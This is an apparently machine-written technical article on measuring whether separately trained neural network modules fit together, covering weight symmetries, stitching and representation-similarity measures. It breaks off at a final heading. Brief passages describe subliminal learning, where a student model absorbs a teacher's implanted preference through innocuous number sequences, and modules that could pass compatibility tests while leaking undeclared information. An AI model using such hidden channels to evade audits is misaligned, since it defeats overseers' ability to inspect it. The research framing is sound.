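# Measuring whether independently trained neural network modules fit together

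## What it means for neural modules to interface cleanly

Composability is the degree to which separately trained neural network modules can be joined or swapped while the whole system still does its job. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the function performs a task well. Two networks can learn the same task equally well and still have incompatible parts. If you cut both in half and connect the front of one to the back of the other, the hybrid will usually do no better than guessing. This is a problem for engineers who want to build large systems out of neural modules, and for anyone who hopes to check such a system part by part.

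### A classifier cut in two

Take a small image classifier: a photograph goes in, one of ten labels comes out. The network works through a series of steps called layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the whole as a composition,

f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽²⁾ ∘ f⁽¹⁾,

in which each layer turns the vector it receives into a new one. The single numbers in such a vector are activations. The full vector that the network produces at a given layer for a given input is its representation of that input at that layer. (For N inputs, Klabunde and colleagues stack these vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron.)

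Cutting the classifier somewhere in the middle splits it into two modules. The front half turns a photograph into a representation, and the back half turns that representation into a label. A module is a part of a network, or a whole network, that takes inputs from other parts or passes outputs to them. The interface is the point where one module's output becomes another's input, along with any conventions the two must share there. The front half is the sender and the back half is the receiver. A module is frozen if its weights stay fixed while someone joins or tests it. A receiver that isn't frozen can learn to use almost any informative signal, so its success is little evidence that the two modules fitted before that training.

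Networks trained on the same labels agree on what their outputs mean. If the labels make the third output stand for "cat" in one network, it stands for "cat" in all of them. Klabunde and colleagues point out that internal representations have no such fixed semantics. Training rewards the final answer, so the two halves of one network develop a shared convention for the representations passed between them, but nothing pushes a second network towards the same convention.

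In *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2020) trained one 56-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 and another on STL-10, two collections of small photographs with nine classes in common. They cut both networks at the same layer and connected the front of each to the back of the other with no further training. The hybrids classified 10.6% of the images correctly, which is chance level, compared with 85.6% for the intact networks.

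The vectors in that experiment had the length the receiving module required. Bagheri (2026) argues in *Neural Interoperability Protocols* that modularity takes more than matching shapes, and tested this on eight tiny networks. Each looks up the value belonging to a key and passes a signal of four numbers halfway through. All eight scored 100% on their own task. Four had trained on the task alone, and when one received another's signal, it answered correctly 35.65% of the time. The other four had extra training that tied the four numbers to a shared public meaning, and they made no errors when they exchanged signals. With four networks per group, the size of the gap is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 28 to 100 percentage points), but perfect accuracy on the task clearly did not ensure that networks used the signal in the same way.

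### How independent is "independently trained"?

Independently trained networks may differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They may also differ in their data, objective (the quantity that training minimises), architecture, and developer.

Many of today's models are made by fine-tuning a common pretrained base, which means training a finished general model a little further on a narrower task. Two models made from the same base began as the same network, though they may have had different data and different owners since. When Gygli and colleagues gave their two classifiers the same random starting weights, accuracy after the swap rose from 10.6% to 25.1%. When both started from the same pretrained weights, it rose to 74.3%.

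*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes the same divide in a related technique, which combines several models into one by averaging their weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base often average well without adjustment, partly because pretraining has already determined what each neuron does. Models trained from different starting points generally need their neurons matched first. So a successful exchange of modules between models that share a base is weak evidence that it would work between models that don't, and calling two modules "independent" means little unless we know whether they share a base.

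The best attempt to separate the factors concerns a different channel, subliminal learning. A teacher model with an implanted preference, such as one for elephants, writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers picks up the preference, although no animal appears in them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted the students that ended up more likely to name the animal than any student in the control group.

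| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (both Pythia) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

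Transfer falls steeply once the models are no longer identical, but even in the last rows the count of such students was far above what chance would produce. There is no fixed ranking of what matters most. Among the OLMo models, pairs that shared only their training corpus did better than pairs that shared only their starting weights (48% against 37%). The signal travels through training data and changes the student's weights, so these figures do not measure an interface between activations. They do show that it is hard to make models with nothing in common, and that having a little in common can be enough for some transfer.

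A difference in developer is the hardest kind of difference to arrange in an experiment. Bagheri used clean-room rules, under which whoever trains a later model may use the published description of the interface and public data, but may not look at the earlier models' weights, activations or signals. These rules are stricter than those in most work in the area, but all the models came from one coordinated research project, and Bagheri states that they are not systems designed independently by third parties. Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, instead used four openly available language models that different organisations had trained on different data.

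### Three demands on a clean interface

From here on, we call an interface clean if the modules work together with little or no fitting, the signal has the same meaning in both, and only declared information passes between them.

Researchers differ on how much fitting counts as "little". Gygli and colleagues allow none. They call two networks compatible if the swapped halves do significantly better than chance without further training, and perfectly compatible if the swap does not reduce accuracy. Many other researchers allow a small trained layer between the two frozen halves, a method called stitching. The more that layer can learn, the more of the resulting accuracy may come from the layer rather than from how well the halves fit together.

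"As the sender meant it" is shorthand for saying that the receiver should infer from the signal what the sender's own later layers would have inferred. The online essay *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* similarly defines an interface as a channel on which every message specifies one action that the receiver must take. Its example is a customer who orders sculptures from an artist by number, which works only if "1" always refers to the same sculpture. Injecting a vector into a network nearly always has some effect, so whether it has the right effect must be tested separately. Piepereit, who injected converted activations from one language model into another while the second was generating text, claims only to have transferred an activation pattern that changes the output, and expressly makes no claim about transferring its meaning.

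The demand that nothing undeclared crosses has its clearest treatment in work on concept bottleneck models. These are networks that must route their predictions through a layer of named concepts, such as wing colour on the way to identifying a bird. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, ask two things of each component zⱼ in that layer: does it encode all of its concept cⱼ, and does it encode only that concept? Ordinary training enforces the "all" and ignores the "only". In the worst case a component labelled "wing colour" could contain the entire photograph and still pass, because one can recover the wing colour from it. The condition that Almudévar and colleagues want is

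I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and X is the input. In words: to someone who already knows the wing colour, the signal gives away nothing more about the picture. Whatever gets across in breach of this is leakage. It needs no elaborate code. If the component is a probability, then 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "black wings", and the difference between them is free to carry something about the species.

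*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage can be useful because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. An animal classifier whose list lacks "scales" will struggle with reptiles unless the missing information gets through some other way, so banning leakage lowers its accuracy. This seems right about accuracy, but it helps less if the interface is meant to let an outsider know what passed between two modules, because useful and harmful leaks are both undeclared. Declaring an extra channel for "everything else" would tell the outsider almost nothing.

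Two modules can also meet one demand while failing another. They may work together perfectly without any fitting *because* something undeclared passes between them.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People say that two networks "share representations" or "are compatible" and mean quite different things by it. At least four claims are in circulation, here in order of how much they would let an engineer do:

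1. **Similarity.** Photographs that lie close together in network A's representations also lie close together in network B's.
2. **Translation.** A fitted map turns A's vector for a new photograph into a good approximation of B's vector for the same photograph.
3. **Replacement.** B's back half labels photographs as accurately from A's vectors, converted if need be, as from its own.
4. **Conformance.** A and B both meet a published interface specification for every valid signal and every permitted use, so that B will also work with a sender that somebody builds next year.

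Researchers routinely offer evidence for one of these as evidence for the next, but for each step an experiment shows that the first can hold without the second.

A high similarity score between two models' representations does not show that any particular translation between them is accurate. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used similarity score. The researchers fitted a linear map between the representations of two models and then corrupted it with a random rotation. The map's R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average, dropped to about −0.96. The CKA score did not change, because CKA compares the two sets of representations without using the map. A good map may still exist in such a case.

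A map that accurately predicts one network's internal vectors from another's may still fail when its predictions replace the real ones. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from a language model with 160 million parameters to a related model with 410 million. The fit was excellent by the usual measures, with an R² of 0.88 and a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.97, both computed on vectors scaled to equal length. But when the translated vectors replaced the larger model's own on questions that take several steps of reasoning, the share of correct answers fell from 8.8% to 0.25%. Correcting the vectors' length raised it only to 0.76%, whereas passing the model's own vectors through the same procedure changed nothing. The larger model was already poor at this task, so the experiment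 could not have shown much of a benefit, but it clearly shows the damage. One likely reason is that a fit averages its errors over the whole vector, while the receiving model may depend heavily on a few directions where the fit is bad. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in deep linear networks, a simplified kind that can be analysed exactly, the hidden representation and the network's function can vary separately. Predicting one network's representation from another's therefore does not establish that the two compute the same thing.

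Successfully replacing a module shows that it works only with the signals tested. In another of Bagheri's experiments, eight networks made 7,168 exchanges through a shared interface and got every one right. Bagheri then fed the receivers hand-made signals in a plain textbook form, with the same intended meaning, and accuracy was 93.75%. Nobody had established that the specification allowed these hand-made signals, so the errors don't prove a breach of it. But the earlier perfect score doesn't establish conformance either, because it covers only the signals those eight senders produced, and conformance applies to all valid signals.

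Networks with more similar features are not always more exchangeable. Gygli and colleagues compared two ways of training networks to be compatible. One gave a feature correlation of 0.38 and an accuracy of 50.1% after modules were swapped, while the other gave a lower correlation of 0.19 but a higher accuracy of 65.8%.

### Why people want modules that fit

The oldest motive is reuse. Gygli and colleagues imagine a designer assembling a vision system from a library of parts, much as a car maker assembles a car. Their more immediate example is a company that runs a classifier on servers, desktops and phones, with a different front half on each. If the front halves are compatible, the company can train one new back half and send it to all of them. Some reuse already happens, and Crisostomi reports that about 30% of the entries on one public leaderboard of open language models were merges of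 existing models.

*What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026) starts from software engineering, where a programmer can trace a fault to one module and replace that module. Changing one behaviour of a trained neural network usually means retraining the whole network.

The same statement lists another advantage of software modules: people can reason about each one on its own. For neural networks, this would mean that an auditor could inspect one module and its interface without inspecting the rest. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* argues that networks must contain specialised modules that exchange consistently formatted messages, so anyone who learns the format can understand a large part of the model at once and edit it with few side effects. A commenter who had spent five years reading the source code of a large database doubted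 that such modules must exist. The commenter expects working software to lack clear module boundaries by default, and gave the example of a heavily used function of more than 1,500 lines. Another reader replied that even this function has comments dividing it into five phases. If the commenter is right, developers who want auditable boundaries will have to build them in.

Separate auditing also raises a safety question. Suppose inspectors have approved each module by itself, and modules from different developers can be swapped freely through a declared interface. Does this interchangeability give a reason to trust the assembled system, or could two modules pass every compatibility test while still exchanging undeclared information?

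## Why separately trained networks do not fit together directly

For any trained neural network, a vast number of other networks compute exactly the same outputs using different internal signals. Chance largely determines which of these networks a training run produces.

### Changing the signals without changing the function

A simple network with one hidden layer computes h = σ(W₁x) and outputs W₂h. Here x is the input vector, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. Each entry of h is the activation of one hidden unit, or neuron.

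Now list the hidden units in a different order. In symbols, multiply W₁ by a permutation matrix P, which does nothing but reorder. Since σ treats every entry alike, the reordering can happen before or after it:

σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x) = Ph.

If we also replace W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where Pᵀ restores the original order, the output is W₂PᵀPh = W₂h, as before. Only the hidden vector has changed, from h to Ph. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier.

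Many networks use the ReLU function as σ, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU also allows rescaling, because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive a. For example, you can double all the weights going into a unit, halve all the weights coming out of it, and get the same function. If there is no nonlinearity between two weight matrices W₁ and W₂, you can replace them with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A, because (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁. This gives much more freedom than rescaling, since A can mix all the units together.

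Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which of these changes, called symmetries, each common nonlinearity permits. The S-shaped sigmoid function permits only reordering, while ReLU permits reordering combined with positive rescaling. They also proved that when a ReLU network is cut in two, the change multiplies the front half's output by a matrix A, and the back half begins by multiplying by A⁻¹. The two cancel within one network, but if you join the front of the altered network to the back of the original, the back half receives input that is still multiplied by A.

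Each component of a transformer has a different mix of symmetries. The layers all read from and add to one running vector, the residual stream. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) explain that one can rotate this whole vector and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the network's function. Inside the feed-forward layers, usually only reordering the neurons preserves the function. If parts of two separately trained transformers are joined between layers, their residual streams may differ by a rotation in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which matching individual neurons would not undo.

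### Two units, worked through

The following pair of networks combines two small examples from Godfrey and colleagues. Each network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, computes a score for "cat" and a score for "dog", and picks the label with the higher score.

- Network A computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₂). Its scores are cat = 3h₁ and dog = h₂.
- Network B computes h₁ = ReLU(2x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁). Its scores are cat = 1.5h₂ and dog = h₁.

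Both give cat = 3·ReLU(x₁) and dog = 2·ReLU(x₂) for every possible input. But B has the units in the opposite order, and its unit for x₁ runs at twice the scale. To convert A's hidden vector into B's, multiply it by the matrix M with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0). For the input (1, 2):

| Network | Hidden vector passed on | Scores (cat, dog) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | (1, 4) | (3, 4) | dog |
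| B alone | (4, 2) | (3, 4) | dog |
| Front of A, back of B | (1, 4) | (6, 1) | cat |
| Front of A, then M, back of B | (4, 2) | (3, 4) | dog |

The unconverted hybrid outputs "cat" for every input that both originals label "dog". A's signal still contains all the information needed, and a single fixed matrix applied at the join fully corrects the mismatch.

Other matrices can do more damage. If we rotate the vector before it enters the ReLU, different numbers become negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. In general, no later matrix can undo this for all inputs. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers by transforming the signal entering one ReLU layer, freezing everything up to that point, and retraining the later layers. The networks lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

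### How much of the real mismatch is reordering?

The argument so far shows that networks can differ by a symmetry, but not that two real training runs differ *only* by one. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on 32 pairs of five-layer classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and about 91% accurate. They joined the front of one network to the back of the other through a trained matrix that could only reorder and rescale channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across the image). At all but one of the layers they tried, the joined network lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy. With a matrix free to mix all the channels, they nearly recovered the original accuracy.

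Reordering and rescaling therefore account for much of the mismatch in these networks, though some of it requires mixing. The researchers also tried matrices of very low rank, which did worse despite having more adjustable numbers than the rescaling, so not every small trained matrix works as well. The pattern depends on the architecture. In a narrower residual network, where some connections skip over layers, reordering and rescaling did worse than every alternative at layers inside the skipped blocks.

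Ainsworth and colleagues studied the same question through the weights. They tested a 2021 conjecture by Entezari and others that most networks found by ordinary training have almost no loss barrier between them once their neurons are put in the right order. To measure the barrier between networks A and B, they moved in a straight line from A's weights to B's and recorded the loss (the error that training minimises) along the way. The barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss of the two ends. Without reordering, it is usually large, because averaging two unrelated neurons produces a neuron that matches neither.

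That reordering is hard to find among so many. One method runs both networks on the same data and pairs up neurons whose activations match, which is an assignment problem with fast, exact solutions. Another compares only the weights. That problem is provably hard for networks of more than two layers, since each layer's order affects the next, so Ainsworth and colleagues used an approximation. Their method finds the best order for one layer while keeping the others fixed, then moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing improves. This takes seconds and needs no data. A third method trains the reordering itself and gave the best results, but it took far more computation.

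On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, it vanished for residual networks much wider than the standard size, but not for standard ones. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, matching lowered the barrier by 67%. Failing to find an order that removes the barrier doesn't refute the conjecture, because one may still exist. But Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed by hand solutions to a task that no reordering can connect without a barrier, so the effect depends on which solutions training tends to find.

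Later work has narrowed the claim further. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that rescaling alone can make the barrier between two equally good solutions arbitrarily large. It suggests that experiments rarely run into this because ordinary training reaches only a small part of the possible solutions. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that connectivity after matching improves with width and gets worse with depth. For transformers, Theus and colleagues found that reordering often leaves a barrier. When they also allowed rotations of the residual stream and matched attention heads, they obtained low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 language models, and between image transformers.

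*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers fixed some of each neuron's weights in advance, so that no two neurons were interchangeable. Networks trained this way could be connected by a straight line in weight space without first matching their neurons. This is good evidence that symmetry causes much of the mismatch, because removing the symmetry removed the need for alignment. However, a low barrier is a result about blended weights, which matters most for weight averaging. It doesn't directly test whether one network's back half can use the other's signals.

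### When equal outputs force related representations

All of this leaves open whether two networks with the same behaviour *must* have internal signals that some matrix can convert. For the last representation before the output, there is a theorem. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that assign a probability to each label y by the rule

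p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the last representation of the input, g(y) is a vector belonging to the label, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Many classifiers have this form. So do GPT-style language models, in which the labels are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

Suppose that a second model, with functions f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. Pick two labels, a and b, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sums cancel, and taking logarithms gives

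(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

Each pair of labels gives one linear equation relating the two representations. If each representation has M numbers, then M suitable pairs give M equations, or Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between label vectors. When both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = Af(x) with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ, and A is the same for every input. The outputs therefore determine the representation up to an invertible linear map, a property called linear identifiability.

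The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is called the diversity condition, and it needs at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 meets it easily, with roughly 50,000 tokens and a representation of at most a few thousand dimensions. A classifier with ten labels can meet it only if its representation has at most nine dimensions, so the theorem doesn't cover one whose last representation has 512.

The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers, where one would usually want to cut the network. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that, after the best linear alignment, the last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers were. This resembles what the theorem predicts, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply because the four models differ in width and don't produce identical outputs.

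Real models never have exactly equal outputs, and nearly equal outputs guarantee much less about their representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, while no linear map relates their representations. Their construction arranges the labels differently in each model, then lengthens the label vectors until both models put nearly all their probability on the same answer. The models still differ in which wrong answer is the runner-up, but the wrong answers have so little probability that this difference adds almost nothing to the divergence. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation after the best linear alignment (1 would be a perfect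 linear relation) never rose above 0.001.

Something similar happens in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier repeatedly, limiting its last representation to two numbers so that they could plot it. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This shows that networks can perform equally well with different representations. It is a weaker result than the theorem because the two runs' output probabilities were not close (the divergence was about 1.1). In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

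*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, compares models' logits, the raw scores f(x)·g(y) before they become probabilities. If two models' logits are close, their last representations must be nearly linearly related. But a small KL divergence implies close logits only if no label ever has a probability below some floor τ, and even then the squared logit distance is bounded by the divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so that factor is more than 20 million and the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

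This matters for making a replacement module by imitation. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities, usually by minimising this divergence. Nielsen and colleagues found that such a student can match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear readout could recover from the teacher. Training the student on logits preserved those concepts better.

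### Layers that trained together

An older experiment points to a difficulty that does not depend on two networks using different coordinates. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer classifier on each. These classifiers reached 62.5% accuracy. They then copied the first few layers of the B network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B again from new random weights.

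When Yosinski and colleagues froze the lowest one or two layers of a trained network and retrained the layers above from scratch on the same task, the new network matched the original's accuracy. When they froze three to six layers, accuracy fell, most of all at four and five, and with seven it was almost back to normal. The frozen layers still provided the information needed, because the original upper layers had used it to reach 62.5% accuracy. But training from scratch failed to find upper layers as good as the ones that had developed alongside the lower ones, a problem the paper calls fragile co-adaptation. When the copied layers were allowed to keep learning too, the drop in accuracy disappeared.

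They then froze layers from the A network and trained new upper layers on B. Accuracy fell for two reasons. The broken co-adaptation was the main cause at layers three to five, and features too specialised to the old classes were the main cause at layers six and seven. With seven layers transferred, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points, or by about 25 when one half of the classes were man-made things and the other half were natural ones.

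Each of these networks took nine and a half days to train, so there are few runs behind each point. The design dates from 2012, and the size of the effect may well be different in current architectures. In a modular system, a poor result after retraining one side of a cut doesn't prove that the signal was poor. Godfrey and colleagues avoided having to rediscover a good back half by keeping both trained halves and fitting only the matrix between them, and they lost little performance.

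### What no conversion can restore

Some mismatches would remain even with the best possible conversion. If the sender gives two inputs the same representation, h(x₁) = h(x₂), then T(h(x₁)) = T(h(x₂)) for every conversion T, linear or not. The receiver therefore can't treat the two inputs differently, even if its task requires it.

The two-unit network A discards information in this way. The inputs (−1, 2) and (−5, 2) both give the hidden vector (0, 4), because ReLU turns every negative number into zero. A receiver cannot recover how negative x₁ was from this vector. Similarly, a network trained to tell cats from dogs may discard fur colour, and a network that relies on different cues from the receiver may discard the cues the receiver uses.

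Information about a vector's length can also be lost. If the sender's vectors are all twice as long as those the receiver was trained on, a matrix that halves them corrects the mismatch. But many networks contain a normalisation step that divides a vector by its own length, which makes (1, 4) and (2, 8) identical. If the receiver uses length, for example as a measure of how strong the evidence is, no fixed factor can recover it after this step.

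The same holds for invariances, the changes in the input that a network has learned to ignore. An animal classifier can safely give a photograph and its mirror image the same representation, but a module that reads printed letters can't use that representation to tell "b" from "d".

The sender's own accuracy does not reveal the problem in any of these cases, because its later layers never needed the information it discarded. This is why Bagheri asks that modules agree on both how to interpret a signal and what computation it must support.

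## Measuring how similar two representations are

Two networks with 24 layers each can be joined in 576 places, and testing every one takes a lot of compute. A similarity measure is a first check that needs less compute. It compares the two networks' representations of the same inputs and produces a single score, without joining the networks. The hard part is deciding which differences should count. Equivalent networks can differ by a reordering, a rescaling or a rotation, so comparing activations number by number would make almost every pair look dissimilar. But any difference the measure ignores is still there when the modules are joined, and something at the join has to correct it.

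In the formulas below, X and Y are matrices of the two networks' representations of the same n inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. X and Y may have different numbers of columns. Researchers first subtract each column's average from its entries.

### The main measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones:

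ρᵢ = max corr(Xuᵢ, Yvᵢ).

The usual CCA score is the average of the ρᵢ. Multiplying X or Y by any invertible matrix doesn't change this score, because the weights uᵢ and vᵢ can absorb the matrix. A trained linear layer between two modules can absorb it too, so CCA may suit modules joined this way. But CCA gives as much weight to a direction in which the signal barely varies, which may be noise, as to the one in which it varies most. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proves that any measure with this invariance is useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, some invertible matrix will map almost any set of vectors exactly onto any other, so almost every pair of representations gets the same score.

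Projection-weighted CCA replaces the plain average of the canonical correlations ρᵢ with the weighted average Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. The weights are αᵢ = Σⱼ|⟨Xuᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, where xⱼ is the j-th column of X, so directions that account for more of X count more. Because these weights depend on X's axes, rotating X can change the score. But if Y is X times an invertible matrix, every ρᵢ is 1, so the score is 1 whatever the weights are.

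Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought into this field, compares relations between inputs. Each network has a table of dot products between its vectors for every pair of inputs, and CKA measures how well the two tables line up. The formula simplifies to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling either representation leaves it unchanged, while stretching only some directions does not. CKA became the standard choice partly because it was far better than CCA at matching up the corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds.

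Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects X to bring it as close as possible to Y, then measures the gap that remains:

d(X, Y) = min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖∗,

where R ranges over rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Here 0 means a perfect match. Researchers often divide X and Y by their norms first, which removes overall scale and keeps the distance between 0 and 2.

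Mutual nearest neighbours is the loosest of these measures. For each input i, list the k inputs whose vectors are closest to it in X, do the same in Y, and work out the fraction that the two lists share:

mNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nˣ(i) ∩ Nʸ(i)| / k.

The score stays the same under any change that preserves the lists. These changes include rotation, uniform scaling, and many distortions that multiplying by a matrix could not undo.

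All these measures give a perfect score when Y is a rotated copy of X. But a frozen receiver can fail completely on a rotated copy of its usual input, so a perfect score does not prove that two modules fit without conversion.

### CKA by hand

Suppose that a sender represents four photographs with two neurons:

(3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1), (−3, −1).

The first number is 3 for outdoor scenes and −3 for indoor ones. The second is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The receiver outputs "cat" if the second number is positive and "dog" otherwise, so it labels all four correctly.

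Now set the second number to zero in every row and call the result Y. Both columns of X average zero, and XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(36² + 4²) ≈ 36.2. For Y, only the 36 remains, and the same is true of YᵀX. Therefore

CKA = 36² / (36.2 × 36) ≈ 0.994.

The score is almost perfect, but the receiver now outputs "dog" for every photograph. This table shows the same calculation for two other changes, along with the other measures (Procrustes distance uses normalised matrices, and k is 1 for neighbours):

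| Change to the second number | Mean CCA | Projection-weighted CCA | CKA | Procrustes distance | Mutual neighbours | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip its sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Set it to zero | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.994 | 0.10 | 1 | 50% |
| Multiply it by 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0 | 100% |

Flipping the sign is a reflection, so it changes none of the five measures. It makes every answer wrong, but one fixed matrix at the join would correct them. Nothing at the join can repair the deletion, because the information is gone. The deletion barely changes CKA, because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. The neuron that determines the answer contributes 4² = 16 of the total of 1,312, or about 1%.

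Multiplying by 10 does not harm the receiver, yet CKA drops to 0.20 and the neighbour score to 0. CCA does best in this example, but its score would have fallen just as much after the loss of a neuron that contained only noise.

### How the measures do on real networks

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ran the deletion test on BERT, a language model. They removed the principal components (independent directions of variation) of its last layer, starting with the weakest. To see what was lost, they trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to judge sentiment from the remaining components. They counted a deletion as detected once the damaged representation scored as less similar to the original than the representation from a BERT model trained with a different random seed.

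The probe's accuracy was 80% before any components were removed, with chance at 50%. Projection-weighted CCA detected the damage after about 55% of the components had been removed, when the probe's accuracy was 75%. Procrustes distance detected it only after about 85% had been removed, when accuracy was 70%, and CKA only after 97%, when accuracy was 63%. But projection-weighted CCA was too sensitive to the random seed. It scored layer 7 of one BERT model as less similar to layer 7 of another than to any other layer of its own network.

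Ding and colleagues then checked more broadly whether larger differences in score went with larger differences in performance, and found Procrustes distance the most consistent measure. No measure did well on the hardest cases. Across 100 image classifiers that differed only in their seed, the rank correlation between a measure and accuracy on corrupted images was about 0.05. These tests are also less demanding than joining two networks, since they train a new probe on the representation or run the network it came from. A frozen back half from another network can't adapt to its input as a new probe can.

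Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, tested a stretch like the harmless one in the last row of the table on a real network. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier's last hidden representation of 10,000 images and moved one class of images further and further away, in a direction that crossed no boundaries between classes. A single linear classifier could still label both versions with over 90% accuracy, but CKA between them fell towards zero. Moving just one image far enough also made CKA collapse. They proved that, for n images, the limit when one image is moved shrinks roughly as 1/n, so adding more images doesn't protect against an outlier.

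They also trained a classifier with 85.9% accuracy to keep its outputs while changing the grid of CKA scores between its layers. Accuracy was still 85.5% after they pushed all the scores up, and 85.4% after they pushed them all down. When they made the grid form a picture of a Christmas tree or a goblin, the classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. A CKA score is therefore weak evidence if it comes from a developer who controlled the training and wanted a particular result. The experiment doesn't show that a frozen receiver would work with the altered signals, because the whole network could adjust during this training.

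Switching to another measure does not solve the problem in general. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of six tests for 24 measures, covering 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four use models or layers whose relation is known from how they were made. For example, networks trained on correct labels should resemble one another more than they resemble networks trained on random labels. No measure performed best in every setting. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Jaccard similarity, which is related to mutual nearest neighbours, ranked first for vision models.

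A small choice in preparing the data had a large effect. The benchmark includes Procrustes distance with and without dividing by the norm. For BERT models trained on partly random labels, the version that kept the norm separated the groups much better (0.86 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect), because the norm held useful information that normalising removed. Most of the benchmark's tests use only the last hidden layer of each network, and all the networks are classifiers, so its rankings may not apply to joins in the middle of a network.

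### Do capable models converge?

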